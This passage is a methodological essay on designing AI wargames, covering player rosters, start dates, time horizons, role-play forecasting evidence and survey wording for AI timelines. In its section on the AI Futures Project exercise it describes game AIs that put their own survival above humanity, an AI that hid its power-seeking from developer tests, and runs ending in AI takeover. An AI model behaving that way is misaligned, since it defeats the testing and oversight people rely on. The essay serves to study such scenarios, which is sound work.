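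The most striking result is that no team in these games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many players were themselves worried about AI safety, so the result probably reflects the goals of their roles rather than their own opinions. Teams often reached the technology on the final turn, when waiting meant giving up the win with no later turn in which to benefit. The facilitators also remember games in which players paused development earlier, and those often ended better. The result shows how strongly a role can pull people away from their own views, but it is much weaker evidence of how real companies would behave, because they don't face a known final turn.

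### The actors and players that Intelligence Rising missed

The facilitators acknowledge gaps in their roster. The game follows large companies, although small start-ups were leading the development of the most innovative AI and producing the best products. Start-ups could appear as shock events but had no part in the larger story. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. In effect, one player represented both companies, so the game could not show a split between them.

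They also defend the small roster. In the early free-form games they tried other teams, and found that actors who neither had advanced AI research nor directly governed it had few moves and tended not to change the outcome much. On this view, power over AI is so concentrated that four teams can produce a fairly plausible story.

Few organisers test their roster, so this experiment deserves some credit, but it supports only a narrow claim. The games were about who would build the most advanced AI, so an actor with no research to direct will look unimportant. A court, a trade union or an electricity company might matter far more in a game about whether the public accepts the technology. The facilitators also had to decide what the extra teams could achieve, and an actor they expect to be weak will probably get weak results. The facilitators themselves think a larger wargame with many more actors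 would be prudent where resources allow.

The players were a fairly narrow group. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who work on AI risk. Most of the others came about through word of mouth among groups interested in the subject. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight entirely online. The only in-person game outside Europe and North America was in Singapore. The facilitators say the players tended to be younger, more educated and more affluent than average.

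In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen more than half were training to do so. This background helps more when an exercise depends on technical knowledge than when players must portray a foreign government. Players came mainly from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable as Western actors than as China or a Chinese company. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. The facilitators add that it is unclear whether players who felt confident in a role also portrayed it accurately.

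One of the more surprising findings was that players acting as the Chinese government tended to give priority to safe AI. In games that China "won", safety risks were often as low as the players could make them. Partly because of this, the three facilitators became more accepting of a Chinese victory in an AI race, especially with an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. But the finding mostly describes how people in Europe and North America who worry about AI risk behave when they play China. These games cannot show whether players with experience of Chinese government would have behaved differently.

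Forty-three games with similar players and the same three facilitators can establish that a pattern recurs among such players, but not that it would recur among different ones. A dozen games with officials from Beijing, New Delhi and Brasília would therefore add more than another forty like these.

### Animal advocates in an AI race

Adding missing actors does not guarantee that they will affect the outcome, as an exercise on AI and farm animals showed. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a session in Warsaw in September 2025 in which 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds over three hours. The organisers wanted to test whether the movement's strategies would hold up under fast AI progress and geopolitical stress. They assigned roles based on the players' expertise, covering governments, leading AI companies, livestock companies, makers of meat alternatives,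 advocates, funders and the media.

The scenario began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens to parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI. By the last turn, China was stockpiling food, a short agreement to pause AI had collapsed, and the players seemed to be heading for a third world war. Every run of the game ended in escalation between the United States and China. One participant observed that both versions of the animal game had ended this way and sidelined animal welfare.

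One explanation is the game's origin. Sentient Futures had adapted it from the tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario about a race to superhuman AI. The organisers first ran that exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. They then wrote a new scenario about animals for one event, and modified the game again for Warsaw. The new roster included animal advocates, but the players still faced a race between two great powers. A government can undo a year of campaigning in one move by banning a product or cutting off chip exports.

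The other explanation is that an AI race really would lead people to neglect animals. The runs cannot show which explanation is right, because all of them started from a game about a race. The players' backgrounds add to the uncertainty. Animal advocates played the governments and the AI companies, and the organisers acknowledge that the results were only as good as the players' ability to take on their characters' perspectives.

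The middle of the game was more informative than the end. When the European Union blocked the Chinese chicken, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market, so a regulator that could withhold market access won a concession that mass campaigns in Africa had not. Advocates also organised a strike by vegan employees at an AI company over the use of its technology in livestock farming. The strike worked until the company had AGI, which made the employees replaceable, and the US government ordered their dismissal. Researchers could strike in this game because someone was playing an advocate, whereas Intelligence Rising represents research as a score. The strike suggests that employees may have the most influence before their employers can replace them, a hypothesis advocates could examine further.

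Another episode suggests that the exercise needed a role for retailers. Welfare groups and livestock companies started to agree on measures of animal health that automated farms could monitor, but the work lost momentum for lack of policy support, enforcement and commitments from retailers. Sentient Futures does not list retailers among the kinds of role in the exercise. A supermarket buyer in the room could have offered to stock only chicken from monitored farms, and the players would have seen how much difference that offer made.

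Sentient Futures would now require more of the players' actions to concern animals and fewer to concern the race. This would probably yield more ideas for advocates, but it would also change the question, since a game that requires governments to think about animals can't test whether they would do so unprompted. The organisers could instead state the great-power conflict as a premise, present it through injects, and give the seats this frees to retailers, food regulators and farmers. They would then be asking what advocates could achieve during such a conflict.

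### Business and civil society in RAND's exercises

When the players take the roles of government officials, they tend to recommend things for government to do. The ten runs of Viral Uplift that Shenk and colleagues summarise are typical. They led to proposals for the US government to improve biological surveillance, monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities, and do more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

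RAND has since widened its scope. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, studied how business and civil society could help to manage the risks of AI that transforms society. They started from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage these risks in time, and drew on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises. They identify three kinds of contribution:

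- Companies that develop or use AI can manage technical risks directly. A leading developer might set up a separate risk department with a formal way to escalate problems, while a small firm might begin with a named executive in charge and a list of where it uses AI.
- Large customers, investors and insurers can reward safer developers, for example by writing safety criteria into purchasing and into the checks they make before investing.
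- Employers, unions, charities and community organisations can plan for job losses, pay for retraining and give people credible information about AI.

A simulated meeting of the president's security advisers would probably not produce much of this. Its members could ask insurers for help, but none of them would know what an insurer wanted in return. But Cibralic and colleagues combine the exercises with the interviews and the published research, so the three roles did not come from play alone. An insurance specialist could have suggested the insurer's role in an interview.

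RAND's own after-action report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), summarises a larger set of 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 with participants from government, business and civil society. One of the scenarios was an economic crisis. In the other, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (Society Speaks, 2026), a page on a public discussion site.

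In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job too fast for existing safety nets. The games were designed around an economy disrupted by AI, but the players themselves identified the labour market as a place where the disruption would be hard to manage. The report's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Although people from business and civil society took part, the report still describes the main gap as one in government.

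RAND changed both the question and the roster between the earlier reports and these, so comparing them can't show that the new roster produced the new findings. In the security exercises, RAND asked what the US government should do, while Cibralic and colleagues asked how actors outside government could help. A group of security officials would also have talked about insurers if asked what insurers could do. To separate the two effects, RAND could give the Viral Uplift scenario and its original question to a group that includes a hospital director, an insurer and the head of a company that makes DNA to order. If that group proposed the same capabilities as the officials did, the roster would matter less than it appears.

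### Role-play and the outcomes of real conflicts

All these exercises concern futures that nobody can check yet. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested role-play on real conflicts whose outcomes could be checked. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green gave descriptions of six conflicts to three groups and compared their forecasts of what the parties would decide. The first group used unaided judgement and made 207 forecasts. The second group, 21 game theorists (experts in the mathematics of strategic choice), made 99. In the third group, 933 people acted out the conflicts as the parties, and their decisions served as 158 forecasts.

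Averaged over the six conflicts, 64 per cent of the role-play forecasts were right, compared with 37 per cent of the game theorists' forecasts and 28 per cent of the unaided forecasts.

Thinking hard about each side's point of view was little better than guessing when Green and Armstrong tested it on nine conflicts in *Role thinking* (2011). Students who considered how each party would see the situation were right 33 per cent of the time, and a more expert group of naval postgraduates 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups of novices who played out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. The gain seems to come from the interaction, in which each side has to respond to what the other has just done. People find it hard to follow several rounds of this in their heads.

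This is the best reason to expect that a well-chosen set of roles can improve a forecast, but the evidence has limits. Nine conflicts is a small sample. Many of the 158 role-play forecasts in the first study concern the same dispute, so they are not independent tests, and an unusual dispute can shift the average a good deal. The methods also differed in more than one way. Game theorists are unlike students in many respects, and role-players discuss the problem with others while they play, so some of the gain may come from discussion. Participants also chose from a short list of decisions, which players in an AI exercise do not have.

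The biggest difference between Green's work and AI exercises is in the choice of roles. Green worked with disputes whose main parties were known, so the players had the right roles from the start. The designer of an exercise about 2030 has to guess who the parties will be. If the outcome depends on a company that does not exist yet, accurate role-play by everyone else may not help.

Organisers who cannot get ministers to attend can take some comfort from the experiments, since the role-players who reached 60 per cent were novices. Having the right sides present may matter more for predicting what opposing sides will decide than having distinguished people play them. An exercise about advanced AI is harder for novices, though, because they also need to know what the technology can do.

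### Drawing up and testing a roster

It works better to start from the guiding question and choose the people last, because designers who start by asking whom to invite will usually get the people who always come. For example, a finance ministry might ask, "AI agents have shut down the payment system for a week. How can people keep buying food, and who has to do what?"

1. **List the decisions that could change the answer.** For each one, write down who can make it, who can block it and who has to carry it out. Shops could sell food on credit, for example. Supermarket chains would decide on this, their lenders might object, and cashiers would have to keep the records. Three actors have appeared that a ministry might not have thought of inviting.

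2. **Get a second list from outsiders.** Ask a shop manager, a mayor and a payments engineer whom they would ring on the first morning, before they see the designers' list. Also ask them who could end the crisis with one decision, and who could make it much worse.

3. **Write a few lines for each actor.** State what it wants, what it can do without permission and what it knows that the others don't. If an actor has choices that could change the answer, it needs a player. If it would respond in only one way, a written rule is enough. Some actors can do little but suffer much, such as pensioners who have no cash at home. They need a voice if the question is partly about what would be acceptable.

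4. **Decide how the background will behave.** Before play, write down what each actor without a role will do if players approach it. The facilitator then has less to invent under pressure, and readers can later disagree with a rule they can see.

5. **Cast the roles.** Put the roster in one column and the players' backgrounds in another. Every important role should have someone who knows it from the inside, or at least someone who has dealt with it for years. Where this is impossible, as it often will be with a foreign government, a specialist can read the record afterwards and mark the moves that seem implausible. Publish both columns with the findings.

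6. **Hold a trial run and keep a log.** Note each time a player tries to reach somebody who has no role, and each time the facilitator speaks for an absent actor. Suppose the players ask three times what the supermarkets will do, and each time the facilitator says that they will cooperate. The plan then depends on a supermarket chain that exists only in the facilitator's head, and the chain should have a seat in the next run.

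7. **Change one seat and play again.** Add the actor that came up most often in the log, in place of the role that did least, and keep the question and the scenario the same. If the main conclusion changes, the report should say that it depends on who was at the table.

The log won't include any actor the players don't think of, and players will probably notice missing people no better than the mechanics noticed missing branches of the fault tree. The outsiders' list is the main protection against this, so it should come from people whose work differs from the designers'. A cashier might point out that the shop's tills and automatic doors run on the same network as its card readers, and that everyone will first need the person with the keys.

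## Setting the starting situation and the time horizon

A role gives a player certain moves, but the moment when play begins determines which of them are still possible. In the finance ministry's exercise about the shutdown of the payment system, for example, if play begins on the first morning without payments, nobody can order shops to install card readers that work offline, although the ministry could have done so a year earlier. If play ends after a week, there is no time for a new law, as in the invented exercise about an escaped model.

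The starting situation therefore removes options that have already passed, and the time horizon removes actions that are too slow to matter. An action can change the outcome only if

t + L ≤ E,

where t is the date when players decide on it, L is its lead time (how long it takes to work after the decision) and E is the date of the event they hope to prevent, or the end of play if that comes first. Players cannot decide anything before the start. An exercise that begins nine months before an event therefore excludes every measure with a lead time of ten months or more.

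RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins after the first attack, so its players could want the tougher infrastructure that Smith and colleagues list as a priority, but they could not build it in time. If play had started two years earlier, the players would have had to pay for that infrastructure and decide what to give up for it.

Leaving options out of an exercise is often right. A crisis team practising its first 48 hours should not spend an hour on legislation. But it is a mistake to report afterwards that players "relied on emergency powers rather than new laws" when the time horizon had ruled out new laws.

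### The date, the imagined time and the hours of play

Designers separately choose the date of the setting, how much imagined time play covers, and how many real hours players spend in the room.

The scenario's date mainly affects which technology and institutions players can take for granted. RAND sets its "Day After" exercises 12 to 18 months ahead, so most current laws and agencies will still exist, whereas players in a RAND workshop set in 2045 could assume much less. A distant date does not give players more time to act, since an exercise set in 2045 could cover a single afternoon.

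The length of time an exercise covers determines which slow processes can appear in it. In Intelligence Rising, two turns cover four years, and the facilitator then decides a US presidential election with a dice roll adjusted for circumstances such as unemployment. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that trust and agreements between countries usually suffered when a Republican president succeeded a Democrat, though this depended on how the players portrayed the new president. The pattern may reflect the players more than either party. But an exercise covering a week could not have raised the question of whether an AI agreement would outlast the president who signed it.

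The players' concerns also changed as the years passed. In the first couple of turns they tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they usually shifted to catastrophic risks. If the games had stopped after two turns, the facilitators would probably have reported that players cared mostly about privacy and disinformation.

The length of a session limits how much thought players can give to each simulated month. A game of Intelligence Rising took about four and a half hours on average, so a four-turn game allows little more than an hour for every two simulated years, including the time the facilitator needs to decide what happened. This affects one of the game's main findings, that cooperation is hard. States often tried to negotiate near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides, and hastily drafted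 agreements often collapsed into conflict in the last minutes of play. Two real governments might have most of two years to negotiate what the players drafted between rounds, so these failures are weaker evidence about diplomacy than they seem.

Designers can cover more imagined time in the same number of hours by jumping ahead. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Utopia or Oblivion?* describes a game on climate change, non-state groups' use of new weapons, and changing ideas of sovereignty. Play began in 2026, which was then five years away, and moved to 2036 halfway through. A jump like this can show players the long-term results of their choices. But somebody has to decide what happened in the skipped years, and if the organisers do, they may shape the world of 2036 more than the players did.

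### Why the AI Futures Project starts in April 2027

The AI Futures Project bases its exercise on *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. In that scenario, AI systems become so useful for building better AI systems that superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. According to the project's *About Us* page, the game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and can run a copy. Research is already speeding up on both sides.

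The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The group has run more than 30 versions. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

The organisers start in April 2027 because they regard it as the last point in their scenario that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think major government intervention is unlikely before somebody automates the work of AI research engineers. They also doubt that any company will soon have good enough security to keep China out, and they see the race getting closer. After that point, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, so they let the players take over when human choices start to matter most.

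This is a sensible way to use four hours, but it requires players to accept the forecasts as given. They cannot regulate the company before it builds the coder or protect the weights before the theft. A minister might reasonably think those decisions are the most worth practising, particularly while there is still time to make them.

The opening as a whole is also less likely than any of its parts. Suppose each of the three forecasts (no major intervention, inadequate security and a close race) has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and that they are independent. The chance that all three are right is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. As with Tversky and Kahneman's marbles, players who find each part believable can easily overestimate the chance of the whole. The date is another source of doubt. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have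 arrived in 2030 if governments had not stepped in. Three more years before superintelligence would give governments many more chances to act before anything like the opening of this exercise.

The pace of AI progress is fixed too. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is an AI researcher's first-hand account of the exercise. Each 30-minute round stands for a few months, and AI abilities grow at the speed described in *AI 2027*. Superhuman AI therefore arrives about eight months after the start, only a few rounds in, unless the players stop it. Most runs end in superintelligence, largely because of this schedule.

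The AI Futures Project also reports cyberattacks in every run, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a third world war in a few. The cyberattacks are not very surprising, since the story opens with stolen model weights. The events that vary are more informative because the opening does not force them. The organisers might learn which earlier decisions affected whether Taiwan was invaded by comparing the runs with and without an invasion.

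If the exercise and the scenario agreed, that would be weak support for either, because each has influenced the other. The group drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, with hundreds of participants, when it wrote *AI 2027*, and the exercises now start from that scenario.

### A human player and dice for the AI

One participant plays the AI. Adler took this role, while others played a US president, a chief of staff and a representative of everyone working on AI safety. The organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its developers want, so Adler rolled dice to set the AI's starting values. The dice gave an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it could not have both. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human goals, one that does not, or a mixture.

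The dice stop the facilitator and the AI's player from choosing a hostile AI to make a better story, but the share of runs with a hostile AI then depends on the odds the designers set. Suppose four sides of a six-sided die produce a misaligned AI, one whose goals its developers did not intend. About 20 of 30 runs will then have a misaligned AI, but that share reflects the die and is not a finding about AI. The runs can still show how people behave when they don't know the AI's goals.

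Adler also points out that any plan a human player makes is probably worse than a real superintelligence's. The problem grows during play, because the AI becomes more capable every round and the person playing it does not. The last rounds, which usually decide how the story ends, are therefore the least reliable guide to what such an AI would do. But the AI's player may also succeed too easily at some things. One participant in other runs doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game.

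### Two variants with opposite endings

That participant had played two variants of the exercise, which ended in opposite ways. The first resembled Plan A from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The news site Semafor summarises it as a temporary pause in frontier AI research while the industry works out how to develop the technology safely. In the first variant, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

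In the second variant, China was the cautious and competent country. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, Europe and the people working on AI safety behaved roughly as the players expected they would in reality. Play began about nine months before superintelligence, and the AIs won easily.

The participant's explanation was bargaining power. If talks fail in the first variant, the United States will probably win the race, with some risk of an AI takeover. China will therefore accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal in that game, but even Brazil, a trading partner, was too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. In the second variant, China has little to offer a country that is ahead and does not worry much about a takeover.

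A second explanation is that China ran out of time. Someone else involved thought that China could have played more aggressively, but nine months is very little time to form a coalition, make an offer and respond to a refusal. If the exercise had started two years earlier, China might have begun bargaining before the American lead was so valuable. An earlier start might help China a great deal if time was the problem, but it would not help much if the problem was bargaining power.

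Chance is a third possibility. In the second run, the AI wanted power but also had some ethical limits. American companies didn't notice its ambitions because they tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI avoided. A different dice roll might have produced a harmless AI, and then China's failure to obtain a pause might not have mattered.

One run of each variant is not enough to tell these explanations apart. If the humans had a 50 per cent chance of winning regardless of which country was cautious, two single runs would still end differently half the time. A quarter of the time, the humans would win the American variant and lose the Chinese one, as happened here. The argument about bargaining power still deserves attention as a plausible account of negotiation, and a specialist in arms control could assess it without playing the game.

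The victory in the first variant also depended on the premise that the leading country had both the will and the ability to pause, which somebody would have to bring about in reality. The exercise could hardly test whether a pause would last. If a 30-minute round covers three months, ten years of Plan A would take 40 rounds, or 20 hours of play. Organisers who want to study the later years of a pause need to start with the treaty already in force.

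### A pace that the designers did not expect

According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, so that players would come away thinking that real AI progress might be faster than they had expected. Most designers would probably set the pace at their best guess instead.

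They also give a practical reason in a footnote. Fast progress kept the geopolitical situation fairly familiar throughout the game. If the most advanced AI took 30 years to arrive, players would have to imagine the politics of several future American presidents, a new generation of Chinese leaders and perhaps a great power that does not exist today. Over ten years, players can rely much more on what they already know.

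This convenience affects the findings, because a game in which technology changes quickly and politics changes slowly will tend to show governments falling behind. The limit of two policy actions per turn already made that result more likely, and the fast pace made it more likely still. At half the speed, the same two actions would have had to deal with about half as many new applications, and some governments that looked slow might have kept up.

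The first reason creates a different problem. The facilitators report that playing the game could greatly change people's beliefs, and that it made the idea of transformative AI seem normal. If the designers set the pace to have this effect, the players' new beliefs are not independent evidence that progress will be fast, because the game was designed to produce them.

The designers write that, to their chagrin, the game's accelerated pace proved more accurate than they had expected, and that the technology tree they designed in 2020 was a surprisingly reasonable model of progress up to 2024. They had not foreseen ChatGPT in particular, although the game did include a boom in AI products.

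This assessment has limits, because the designers were judging their own work and did not score it against a list of dated predictions. Their tree also had only four levels, which makes a rough match easier to find. Still, they were admitting a mistake in their own estimates, and AI experts and professional forecasters had underestimated progress too. The evidence supports the fairly modest conclusion that a designer's median estimate is not a neutral setting, and that an exercise using it can be as misleading as one that deliberately speeds up progress.

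Designers can avoid relying on a single pace of AI progress. *AI Preparedness*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts from five possible paths for AI, ranging from a plateau, where progress slows, to a takeoff, where AI systems automate their own improvement. It aims to find policies for Europe that do not depend on one path. An exercise usually has time for only one or two paths, but even two can be useful. If a plan works when AI takes six years to automate research but fails when it takes two, the organisers learn that adopting it is partly a bet on slow progress.

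### How imagining a scenario changes expectations

The starting situation and the time horizon also determine which events players spend hours imagining, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter win more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning.

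In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. But their predictions of its win-loss record showed no such effect, so imagining does not change every judgement.

Some students in both experiments also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no difference. Organisers therefore cannot assume that the story will have little influence if players spend little time discussing its causes. Telling players that the story is invented is not enough either. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that Carroll's students knew the events were hypothetical.

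Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) similarly note that people believe more strongly in a future event when they can imagine it easily and vividly, and when it fits what they know about their own lives. An official who plays their own job in a crisis that reaches their own office meets both conditions.

It is less clear that imagining a risk changes what people want governments to do. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people picture a policy risk in their own lives. Distant risks felt closer, but whether this changed people's support for policies depended on the subject. Each experiment compared the tool with only one standard story, and both scenarios were about bad futures, so it is hard to say how far the result extends. For an AI exercise, it suggests that how worried players feel and what they would support are two separate measurements.

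The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a larger problem when he tested scenario exercises on political experts, who came to see every outcome as more likely (summarised in Econlib, 2006). Consultants sell such exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, since imagining many futures should make people less sure of any one. Tetlock had the experts work through possible scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes, only one of which could happen, added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent.

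Tetlock's explanation is that detailed stories make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". An expert imagines Quebec leaving, then the eastern provinces drifting towards Ontario, then Alberta moving closer to the United States. Each step adds detail to one story, and nothing reminds the expert to lower the probabilities of the others. The probabilities then add up to more than 100 per cent, as the four answers about a cyberattack did when they totalled 143 per cent, but here the exercise itself created the excess.

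An invented example shows what can happen to a forecast about AI. Before an exercise, an expert considers three possible situations in 2030 and gives these probabilities:

| Situation in 2030 | Before | After | After, rescaled to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments have agreed on a pause | 20% | 45% | 28% |
| An accident has led to strict regulation | 30% | 55% | 35% |
| AI development continues much as before | 50% | 58% | 37% |
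| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Dividing each answer by 1.58 makes the total 100 per cent, but it doesn't correct the forecast. The chance that development continues much as before has fallen from 50 to 37 per cent, even though the expert has learned no new facts. The error is harder to notice in a single-scenario exercise. If the players spend the afternoon on the accident and then give only its probability, they will say 55 per cent, and nobody will see that the probabilities of all the scenarios would add up to more than 100 per cent.

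The exercise made Tetlock's experts less accurate as well as less consistent, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. It most affected the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, when they were working on topics in their own speciality. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, did better because they tended to dismiss the odd possibilities. This complicates the choice of participants, since organisers usually most want to invite open-minded specialists.

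Canada did not break up, though, so anyone who found dramatic change more believable was bound to lose accuracy. Forecasters of AI have mostly made the opposite mistake and expected too little change. An exercise that made rapid progress seem more likely could have improved their forecasts, as the fast pace of Intelligence Rising might have. But the improvement would have been luck, because the same exercise would probably have made a sudden halt seem more likely if the players had spent an afternoon imagining one.

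Scenarios and probabilities can still be used together. Tetlock returns to the subject with Scoblic in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), which argues for combining scenario planning with forecasting. In an exercise, the story can supply the possibilities, but the organisers should not treat the players' confidence in it as a forecast.

### Choosing a start early enough

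Suppose a ministry asks how it could reduce the danger from an AI that can do the work of its developer's researchers. The exercise's designers assume that a company will finish this AI in January 2030. They want four decisions to remain open, and people who know the work estimate how long each would take.

They have four hours. After an hour for the briefing and closing discussion, they have time for six 30-minute rounds, with decisions at the start of each. The table shows how many chances players have to make each decision early enough under three designs. In the first, play starts in April 2029 and each round covers six weeks. In the other two, play starts in July 2027. One has equal rounds of five months, and the other has rounds of 9, 9, 6, 3, 2 and 1 months so that players can spend more time on the final weeks.

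| Decision | Lead time | Latest date to decide | Start April 2029 | Start July 2027, equal rounds | Start July 2027, shrinking rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the company to stop using the AI | 1 month | December 2029 | 6 chances | 6 chances | 6 chances |
| Move its weights to a more secure data centre | 9 months | April 2029 | 1 chance | 5 chances | 3 chances |
| Pass a law requiring outside tests | 15 months | October 2028 | None | 4 chances | 2 chances |
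| Agree on inspections with another country | 24 months | January 2028 | None | 2 chances | 1 chance |

With the late start, players will almost certainly rely on the emergency order. Someone writing up the exercise could then conclude that governments prefer emergency orders to treaties, even though no player could have obtained a treaty in time. The early start removes this problem but still favors emergency orders, because players can order a stop in any round but have only one or two chances to agree on inspections. The shrinking rounds make this bias worse, so although they work well for studying the final crisis, they are a poor choice for comparing treaties with emergency orders.

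The early start also has a drawback, because players who know that the AI will arrive in January 2030 can prepare for it with more confidence than real ministers would have in 2027. To learn whether ministers would act under uncertainty, the organisers need to hide the date and perhaps draw it at random from a range.

Designers can work backwards in the same way for other exercises:

1. **List the decisions that must still be open.** Start from the guiding question and include any decision that the final report might recommend or say that players rejected. Ask the people who would carry out these decisions what they would want to do before the crisis, since designers tend to think first of what happens during it.

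2. **Estimate the lead times.** Ask how long a similar measure took last time, not how long it should take. For a law, count from the first proposal until officials can enforce it. Use a range if people disagree, and plan for the longer end.

3. **Count back from the event.** Subtract each lead time from the date of the event, or from the end of play if that comes first. The earliest of the resulting dates is the latest possible start. Go back a little further so that players have time to notice the problem, argue about it and recover from one failed attempt.

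4. **Fit the imagined time into the hours.** Divide it into rounds and count the chances for each decision, as in the table. If an important decision has only one chance, add a round, make the early rounds shorter or start earlier. If the rounds become too rushed for anyone to negotiate, cut something else.

5. **Check what the opening already assumes.** Write down everything that has gone wrong before the first round and ask who could have prevented it. If those people matter to the guiding question, move the start to a point before their decision. When this makes the exercise too long, run one session before the event and another after it, with a separate question for each.

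6. **Publish what was already too late.** List the excluded decisions beside the results, with the reason for each. A sentence such as "Play began after the theft, so nobody could have prevented it" will stop readers from concluding that the players didn't try.

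## Asking experts for numbers

The exercises compared so far usually differed in several ways at once. RAND's, for example, differed in both the question and the participants. Surveys can avoid this because an organiser can split hundreds of experts at random, give each half a different wording and compare the answers. In groups that large, differences between the people mostly cancel out, so a big gap between the two sets of answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

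Researchers have done this with AI experts several times since 2016. The results also matter for exercises, because a designer who needs an arrival date for advanced AI may well take it from a survey and use it as a premise.

### Two questions about one belief

An organiser can ask experts about the timing of an event in two ways. In a fixed-year question, the organiser names a year and the expert gives a probability, as in "How likely is it to happen by 2050?" In a fixed-probability question, the organiser names a probability and the expert gives a year, as in "By what year is it 50 per cent likely to have happened?"

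An expert's answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions should agree, because both describe the same belief. Let F(t) be the chance, according to the expert, that the event has happened within t years. This is the expert's cumulative distribution, and it never falls as t increases, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. For a fixed-year question, the expert is given t and estimates F(t), while for a fixed-probability question, the expert is given a probability p and estimates the t at which F(t) = p.

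Suppose an expert thinks that the chance of the event still not having happened halves every 20 years. Then

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20), and, read the other way, t = −20 × log₂(1 − p).

| Fixed-year question | Answer | Fixed-probability question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely within 10 years? | 29% | When is it 10% likely? | In 3 years |
| How likely within 20 years? | 50% | When is it 50% likely? | In 20 years |
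| How likely within 50 years? | 82% | When is it 90% likely? | In 66 years |

All six answers lie on one curve, so an analyst with only the left half of the table could draw the curve and work out the right half.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used this idea in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They fitted a smooth curve to the three points each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. They describe the two formats as logically equivalent, but respondents did not treat them that way. Their analysis, which adjusts for region, seniority and a few other characteristics, implies that fixed-probability questions shortened the expected wait for human-level AI by about 29 per cent.

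The effect was larger in later surveys. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that fixed-probability questions shortened the wait by 57 per cent in a 2019 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and assigned half of them at random to each format. The 50 per cent date for human-level AI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years.

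In calendar terms, one half of the sample expected 2040 and the other half 2057. Grace and colleagues weighted the formats equally and reported 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. That shift seems to be a real change of opinion, because both surveys used the same mix of formats, and even the fixed-year half of 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 sample. But switching from one format to the other could have produced a bigger shift without anyone changing their mind.

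No one has shown why the formats produce different answers. People asked for a year may start from today and not count far enough forward, much as people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment moved too little from the number they had been given. People asked about 10, 20 and 40 years have no such starting point, but they may hesitate to write a high percentage for any date.

Some evidence suggests that people's forecasting accuracy is more consistent when they give values for fixed probabilities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the value of the dollar in roubles. In one format, people spread 100 per cent over fixed ranges of values. In the other, they gave the values that matched fixed probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated with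 their accuracy in the last at 0.58 when the probabilities were fixed and 0.26 when the ranges were fixed. This helps an organiser identify good forecasters, but a format that ranks people reliably can still push all their answers in the same direction.

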